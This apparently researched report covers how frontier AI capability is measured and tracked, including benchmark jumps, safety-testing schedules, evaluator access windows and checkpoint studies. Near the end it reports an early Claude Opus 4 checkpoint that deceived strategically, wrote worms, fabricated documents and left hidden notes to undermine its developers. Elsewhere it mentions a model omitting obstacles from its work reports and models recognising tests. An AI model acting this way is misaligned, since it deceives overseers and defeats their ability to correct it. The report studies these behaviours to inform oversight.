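The trend is based on few models. Epoch fitted each line only to models that set a record on release, 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, and sorted them into the two groups partly by hand. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later, so reasoning may not explain the whole acceleration, although the two dates are close enough that the error in either could account for the difference.

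Records on the index now last for weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top as the longest any model has had. In the September data, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points, a difference that is not statistically meaningful. In the year to 9 June 2026, nine models set a new record. Frequent releases help outsiders because less can change between tests of public models, but they help less if the developer's internal models are well ahead of the ones it sells.

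### Why time horizons stopped separating the strongest models

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of skilled human work, a unit people can picture. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase, or almost six doublings. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, but a 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling.

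The ECI and the time horizon agree reasonably well over this stretch. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ratio was 4 points per doubling. At 5 points per doubling, a rate of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months. Growth in both measures sped up in 2024, though Epoch found that the time horizon accelerated by only 40%, less than half as much as the ECI.

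To calculate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks that people have already timed, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works if the model fails a good share of the longer tasks, but by early 2026 there were few tasks left that the best models failed. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

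Past that point, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data. One more success or failure on a handful of very long tasks can move the estimate by many hours, and models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours might get almost identical results. METR said the figures it published in June, around the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. The time horizon therefore measures the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 well, but the step from Sol to Astra poorly. Longer tasks would fix this, but skilled people would have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

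### Jumps that an average hides

A model's overall score can rise smoothly while one of its skills goes from almost nothing to strong. The sharpest case of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model in a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions, and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. When the foundation released it in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

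On the ECI, Opus 5 was only 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6, about half a year of progress at the usual rate. A gain in general capability that modest can still raise a benchmark score from 0.5% to 30% if the benchmark's slope is steep enough to take a model from the flat bottom of the curve to the middle. The slope would have to be more than three times as steep as in the worked example above. Developers may also have found a specific improvement for this kind of task, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

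Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark in a second run. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that in this run the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard test deletes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The model was identical in both runs, so the extra 37 points came from the setup, and only the 62.7% is comparable with the March score.

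Mathematics scores made a similar jump. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The article gives Fable 5's score on the second version of the problem set but doesn't specify the version for Opus 4.5, so changes to the problems could explain part of the increase. The ECI rose by 12.5 points between the same two models.

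The leading model overall doesn't lead in every field. Epoch calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general ECI, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports that Astra, which was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

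The uneven gains in cybersecurity matter more to anyone concerned about dangerous capabilities. The score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports a larger rise, from 55.9% to 88.0% in a single attempt, on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from Sol's 78.5%, so that benchmark can't measure any further improvement. The general ECI would reflect little of this, because Epoch keeps many cybersecurity benchmarks out of it and puts them in a separate Cyber ECI.

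Some jumps also happen in skills the developer did not directly aim for. On RoboDojo, where the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Hindustan Times reports that the improvement extended to tasks the model was never explicitly trained to do. An outsider who had tested Fable 5.1 would have had little reason to expect this improvement.

One response is to replace the single score with several. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index (2026)*, an independent project that rebuilt the index, scores models separately on scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks with tools), fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and older question-answering tests. By its estimates, models have passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge, although according to the post this may reflect broad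 recall more than the ability to do science. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed average people but not experts. Estimating more axes takes more data, and the results are less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution that shifts the forecasts by months to years.

### Traits that worsen from one release to the next

Capability scores mostly rise over time, but behaviour is less predictable. A new model can be worse than its predecessor in ways that matter for users or safety.

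GPT-6 Astra had gains and losses of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. Its accuracy on the same test rose by 4 points, so it had not just become more reluctant to answer. But on a test of long office projects, Astra presented its work less well than Sol, even though its analysis was better. OpenAI then advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as better at making slides, spreadsheets and documents, so presentation may have improved again in that release.

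GPT-6.2 Astra also had regressions that a safety test of GPT-6 Astra could not have revealed. In the system card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model was easier to jailbreak (trick into answering forbidden requests), so it changed how the model handles high-risk requests. Thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem.

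GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes all such comparisons harder, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test can match its predecessor's score and still behave worse in ordinary use. Thezvi therefore reads the unchanged alignment results as a decline, which is a reasonable suspicion, though the scores can't confirm it.

Users' impressions were mixed too. Thezvi judges GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but poor at working out what people want, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do on making its models "nice to work with". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked Astra first on its benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that the model writes cleaner code, since clean code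 can still fail to do the job.

### Whether compute predicts the step

If training compute determined capability, outsiders could predict the size of the next step from a chip count. The table tests this by comparing compute ratios from earlier sections with capability steps from the September ECI data. It excludes compute estimates that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores, because using them would make the test circular.

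| Pair | Change in training compute | ECI step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 5× to 23× | +11.4 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.1× to 0.5× | +12.4 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | At most 1.3× | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Same base model, with more post-training | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4 | About 3× | +0.7 |

The table shows no pattern that would help with a forecast. OpenAI's models improved about as much from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, when compute fell, as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, when it rose. Anthropic released the two Claude models in the last row on the same day, so differences in method should be small, yet three times the compute produced almost no measurable gain. Epoch's compute figures for those two models are speculative, though, and the true ratio could be smaller.

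Compute predicts capability much better when the methods stay the same. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion one, and it scored 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model used roughly fifty times as much compute as the smallest and scored 14 points higher, a gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

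These two rates allow a rough test. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4.5's extra compute should have raised its score 6 to 21 points above GPT-4's. The actual gain was 11.4 points, which is somewhat disappointing because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods. For GPT-5, the same calculation predicts a fall of 2 to 15 points, but the score rose by 12.4, so the prediction was off by at least 14 points.

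Reasoning training is again the obvious explanation, and it also fits the rows for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The change affected the whole industry. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) says gains like this came "largely without the need for larger training runs". Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5 with roughly ten times its estimated compute, scored 3 points lower.

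GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, but its score was close to the trend for that date. Either the extra compute was one of the things needed to stay on the trend, or better methods produced most of the gain and the compute added little. An outsider who knew in advance that OpenAI was using more than 100,000 GPUs could not have predicted the 4-point step, let alone the jump in reverse engineering from 56% to 88%.

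## How often models are tested during training

A developer can't tell from a chip count what its next model will be able to do, so to find out before training ends, it has to test the model along the way. It can test any checkpoint it has saved, and saving one only requires copying the model's weights to storage. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take up about 2 terabytes, and any other data needed to resume training adds to that. A developer that saved a checkpoint every hour would have 2,400 of them after a 100-day run.

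Testing a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities can take days or weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the developers in this industry body run these tests. Automated benchmarks take days. Checking for a specific skill that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as the laboratory technique needed to grow a pathogen, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, because experts have to run some tests by hand and review the results. In the most realistic tests, novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help. The forum thinks these tests cost too much to repeat for every model.

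A partly trained model also needs preparation before testing, because a base model may fail simply by not following instructions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required at least some fine-tuning before a full test, so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. Staff would have to repeat the fine-tuning for every checkpoint they tested.

Between full tests, developers can watch signals that take fewer resources to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or its scores on quick benchmarks. A sudden jump is a reason to look more closely. In April 2025, the forum reported that some developers had begun building dashboards to follow these signals live, though this was not yet established practice. It also warned that nobody can reliably predict what a benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

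### Spacing tests by compute

Anthropic published the first company policy on when to run such tests in September 2023. It committed to testing at every 4× increase in effective compute, a measure that combines raw compute with better methods. Because testing during training is slow, a run could pass a dangerous level of capability before staff noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at a lower level. This buffer was 6×, according to the company's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

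The buffer has to be larger than the increase in effective compute between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the alarm is set at 10, a 6× buffer. If tests are spaced 4× apart, a model that narrowly passes at 9 units will be at 36 by the next test, which is past the alarm but still below the danger level. With a 3× buffer, the alarm would be at 20, and a model that passed at 19 would be at 76 by the next test, already past the danger level. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6× margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

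Other developers chose different intervals. The figures usually cited are 2× for OpenAI's first policy (December 2023) and 6× for Google DeepMind's (May 2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a similar rule from the South Korean company Naver, which aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

The number of tests needed to cross a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the spacing, rounded up. The table shows the results for a gap of 100×, the size of the jump between older GPT generations. It assumes a 100-day run at a steady pace with unchanged methods, so the new model matches its predecessor's compute on day 1. The last test is always on the finished model.

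| Spacing | Calculation | Tests | Days of the tests | Longest stretch without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | log 100 / log 2 = 6.6 | 7 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 100 | 36 days |
| 4× | log 100 / log 4 = 3.3 | 4 | 4, 16, 64, 100 | 48 days |
| 6× | log 100 / log 6 = 2.6 | 3 | 6, 36, 100 | 64 days |

Someone who follows only releases sees the old model and the finished new one, but nothing from the 99 days between them.

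Spacing tests by compute puts most of them near the start of a run, when there is least time to finish them. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full test and the decision that follows. If staff began a test on day 4 and training continued, they would finish on day 34, when the model had used 8.5 times as much compute as the checkpoint they tested. That is more than even a 6× buffer would cover. If they began a one-week test on day 64, the model would have used only 11% more compute by the time they finished.

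Recent steps between releases have been much smaller than 100×. For a 3× step, a developer using 2× spacing would test once during training and once at the end, while a 4× or 6× trigger would not require any test. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules, a model below the trigger needed no further testing. Small steps still added up, because staff compared each model with the last fully tested one.

At the rates found in Meta's Llama models, the 4-point step on the ECI from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a roughly 2× to 3× increase in effective compute. That would have been too small to set off a 4× trigger based on general capability, even though Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's version of the rule suited such cases better because the company measured the increase on automated tests in the areas where it saw a risk.

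### Why post-training needs another trigger

Scheduling tests by the amount of compute used works well for pre-training. The chips do a similar amount of work each day, so staff know weeks in advance when the next test is due. Performance also tends to improve fairly smoothly with compute, so they can compare the results with a curve.

Post-training can greatly improve a model with little extra compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, a rule that required testing whenever raw compute doubled would not have applied to o1, despite its large gain over GPT-4o. Effective compute can in principle include such a gain, but Epoch could calculate it only from the finished models' test scores, so that calculation can't be used to decide whether to test.

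In 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for post-training by counting a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost would make it dangerous. Testers therefore had to anticipate later improvements. Reasoning training soon exceeded the 1% limit, probably starting with o1.

In 2024, Anthropic required a full test after a 4× increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts. It used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic extended it to avoid rushed work after finishing its most recent tests three days late. Some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

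Anthropic had a good reason for the longer interval, because a hurried test can make a model look weaker than it is. But the change took effect in October 2024, a month after OpenAI launched its first reasoning model and shortly before post-training brought much faster gains. The best ECI score has since risen by about 7 points every six months, more than the gain between most successive flagship releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within 133 days, so a six-month limit alone could have allowed all three releases between consecutive full tests.

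### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy no longer uses a multiple of compute to decide when to assess risk. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on internal models that significantly add to certain risks. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model could significantly raise the risk of sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

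The new schedule isn't necessarily slower than the old one. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a 9× increase in effective compute per year, and at that rate a 4× trigger would fire only about every seven and a half months. But the new deadlines are for publishing analyses and don't require testing at any particular point in a training run. The 30 days also begin only when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion about the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

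OpenAI also moved towards case-by-case judgement. According to the excerpts METR collected in December 2025, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI's forecasts point to a severe risk during development, the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wants tests it can run more frequently.

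OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows tests during training but does not specify how often to run them. The rules may have changed again since then, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

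Under the version of its policy that METR quotes, Google DeepMind assesses the first release of each new frontier model and any later version with a material increase in performance. It may run automated tests after a pre-training or post-training run ends. Microsoft has a more definite schedule: it runs a preliminary check during pre-training, after pre-training and before release, and repeats it at least every six months to catch gains from post-training.

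Testing at particular stages of development suits current training better than testing each time compute grows by a set multiple, because it can catch a model whose abilities jumped in post-training. But it is harder to enforce. If a developer had to test at every 4× increase in compute, an auditor with the compute records could count how many tests were due, whereas an auditor can't show that a developer missed a test it promised to run at an appropriate checkpoint.

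### How long outside evaluators get

Invited evaluators usually get access near the end of training. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors, but nearly all include a quotation from the original document. The table shows a selection. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

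| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before release |
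| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these tests. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have met that standard. It began on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR could use the model throughout. The other access periods in the table lasted three weeks at most. Many developers did not disclose how long their outside evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical.

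A short testing window can leave an evaluator unable to assess a model formally. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

### Whether evaluators test the released model

The disclosures for several of these models describe the tested version as early or pre-release. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early one of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and finished on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI could have done more post-training in those two weeks, but the dates alone don't establish whether it did. Miclchen warns that the versions evaluators receive could differ meaningfully from the ones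 customers get.

Some differences between the tested and released versions are deliberate. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse, while the released version should refuse. A difference in underlying ability is more of a problem. If an early checkpoint can perform a dangerous task, the released model probably can too once someone gets around its safeguards. But if the checkpoint fails, that is weaker evidence about the released model, which has had more training.

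Giving evaluators more time before release can mean giving them an unfinished model. If a developer finishes training ten days before release, evaluators can have the final model for ten days at most, so a four-week window has to begin with an earlier version unless the developer delays the release. Sending several checkpoints helps, because evaluators can prepare their tests on the first and repeat the important ones on the last. They still need enough time with the last one, and Apollo received its second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 only ten days before release.

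In its report, the Frontier Model Forum gives the developers' case for short tests. It argues that models that improve only slightly on their predecessors usually need less scrutiny, and that automated benchmarks can often show within days whether a model needs more. Developers can also apply precautionary safeguards and continue testing during a limited release. This is reasonable if the early checks are good at recognising small improvements, but Astra's cybersecurity ability jumped while its general score rose by an ordinary amount. Anthropic conceded that it had approached the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice".

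In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some evaluators say they get days of access where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so a week of access can allow less than a week of work. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. He told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", which makes it risky to demand more time or publish harsh criticism.

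Some evaluators want to start testing models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier to harm. The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing supports his argument, but it also shows that testing has its own risks. Chan thinks earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but doubts that anyone can build a secure enclosure for a model much smarter than its builders.

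## What checkpoints reveal about changes during training

Learning how a model changed during training requires comparing many checkpoints from the same run. Frontier developers rarely give invited evaluators more than one or two, and keep the rest private. Some research groups publish series of checkpoints, though only for much smaller models, and these are the best evidence of what an observer with full access to a frontier training run would see.

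### Public checkpoint series

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and published 154 checkpoints of each. Each training step adjusted the model's weights once, after processing a batch of about 2.1 million tokens of text. The researchers saved the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and further doublings up to 512, then every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each checkpoint after step 1 had used at most about twice the compute of the one before it, and near the end less than 1% more. By comparison, Anthropic's first testing policy called for a test at every 4× increase in compute.

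Training the largest Pythia model took about 2e22 FLOP by the 6ND formula, a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has since published checkpoints from larger training runs. Its first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. In November 2025, Ai2 released checkpoints and data from every stage of the third generation's development. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), calls this the "model flow".

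Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which used Olmo 3 checkpoints, reports that the larger model had trained on about 8.4 billion tokens by step 1,000 and finished the first stage of training at step 656,000. At that rate, the first stage used about 5.5 trillion tokens, or 1.1e24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. For the smaller model, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints 1,000 steps apart near the end of a first stage of 1.4 million steps, so adjacent checkpoints there differ by less than 0.1% in compute.

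Ai2 also released checkpoints from part of post-training, a stage Pythia didn't have. Its announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes four series from reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Most research on checkpoints still concerns pre-training, though, and much of it uses models far weaker than anything OpenAI or Anthropic sells.

### Which abilities appear gradually

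Some scores rise slowly for most of a run. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, on writing step-by-step instructions for practical tasks.

| Stage | Training step | Score | Compute compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9,000 | 0.09 | |
| Pre-training | 46,000 | 2.61 | 5.1× |
| Pre-training | 93,000 | 4.74 | 2.0× |
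| Pre-training | 187,000 | 7.10 | 2.0× |
| Pre-training | 371,000 | 7.66 | 2.0× |
| Pre-training | 557,000 | 8.39 | 1.5× |
| Pre-training | 743,000 | 8.84 | 1.3× |
| Pre-training | 928,646 | 10.43 | 1.2× |
| After mid-training | | 22.29 | |
| After post-training | | 27.36 | |

The score rises at every checkpoint in pre-training, then more than doubles during mid-training, a much shorter stage in which the developer switches to selected data. The table has no checkpoint from inside that stage, so the increase could have been gradual or sudden. It does show that changing the data can matter more than adding a lot of compute. From step 187,000 to the end of pre-training, compute grew fivefold but the score rose by less than 50%.

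Narrower skills can appear suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting weights. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. The probability it assigned to the right digit stayed close to zero for thousands of training steps and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

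When a model learned to repeat the sequence depended partly on chance. All ten versions at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it, but at widely different training steps, and some of the smallest models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The researchers also found what had changed in the model's attention heads, the transformer components that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence. Just after it, some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of the later checkpoint's 16 most important heads on the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one could do the task almost as well as the later one. The checkpoint that failed the test therefore had nearly everything it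 needed to pass, which is a reason to be careful with negative results from models still in training.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on checkpoint spacing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed similar attention patterns in three models of about a billion parameters and could identify most of the relevant heads after 0.3% to 2% of training. But it used just ten checkpoints per model, and it notes that one apparent event in Pythia, at 6 billion tokens, may be two.

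Sudden changes would be less of a problem if they came in a known order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of ten models, including Olmo 3, on 91 simple tasks and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on text, then translation and facts, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar in all the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The models usually learned harder tasks that combined two simple ones after learning both parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned the combined task before at least one of its parts.

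Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use this order to see whether a model is ahead of schedule. This is promising for skills with known components. For example, someone worried about cyberattacks could watch for the skills an attack requires. However, the tasks were very simple, and the agreement between models largely disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level.

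The evidence on when a skill appears is less consistent. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop an ability after the same number of tokens, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models developed abilities earlier. Both studies used Pythia models and some of the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't fully explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves this, a developer can't assume that a large model will learn a skill at the same point in training as a small one did.

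### Whether the metric creates the jump

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since 2022, when the paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reported skills absent in small models and present in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that an all-or-nothing score such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

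The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Then:

- at p = 0.6, it answers correctly 0.6% of the time
- at p = 0.8, 11%
- at p = 0.9, 35%
- at p = 0.95, 60%

Someone who looked only at the final score would think the model had jumped from useless to fairly good, even though the underlying skill had grown steadily.

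This explanation accounts for many published jumps, but not all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, and it reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of a small model's text. The result from Baherwani and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because they plotted the probability of a single correct token, a smooth measure that should have removed the jump, and the jump was still there.

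*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, points out that the two explanations can both be true of one skill. A model might learn several prerequisites gradually, combine them suddenly, and then be graded only pass or fail. An accuracy plot can't separate these possibilities.

Both kinds of score are useful for a dangerous skill. The all-or-nothing score reflects the harm more closely, because an attack that fails just before the end hasn't taken over the network. The smooth score gives earlier warning. If Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about most dangerous skills, a developer that records partial progress can get that warning, but it isn't much help to a customer who sees only whether the finished model succeeds.

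### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Among frontier models, the clearest comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack. The attack on the test network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

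AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The checkpoint couldn't complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimate of the frontier can change with a later version of the same model, without a new release.

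Ten attempts per checkpoint is a very small sample. Nine of the twenty attempts on "The Last Ones" succeeded, and if the two checkpoints were equally good, luck would favour the newer one by this much or more about 18% of the time. The improvement on "Cooling Tower" makes luck a less likely explanation, and so does other evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that the version Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier internal checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead. If these estimates are taken at face value, the later training added about four months of industry progress on these tests.

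The success rate can double without skill doubling, as the ten-token answer showed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest improvement in reliability could have produced most of the change.

The two checkpoints also caused public confusion. Epoch explains that some people called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on scores from the earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's partners were already using the stronger one, so anyone who applied AISI's first result to the released model would have underestimated it.

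### Misbehaviour in three training runs

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either internally or externally. Fortune (2025) reports that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), says the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions.

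Apollo judged that the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. Anthropic, which had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to a known fault that it had not yet corrected. The early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation. Anthropic then trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025.

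This is close to the best case for early testing. The misbehaviour was frequent and easy to recognise, an outside group saw it before release, and the developer published the finding. The episode is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because Apollo's scenarios often included a strong instruction to pursue some objective, and much of the behaviour may have been obedience. The explanation also came from Anthropic, which had to decide whether to release the model.

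In the second case, a model at OpenAI showed awareness of being tested in 2% of its responses at the start of a reinforcement learning run and 20.6% at the end. Such measurements rely on the model's chain of thought, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. Sampling 50 responses at each point would have been enough to notice the rise, since about one would have shown awareness at the start and about ten at the end. With only the finished model, OpenAI could have measured the 20.6% but not discovered that reinforcement learning had raised the rate tenfold.

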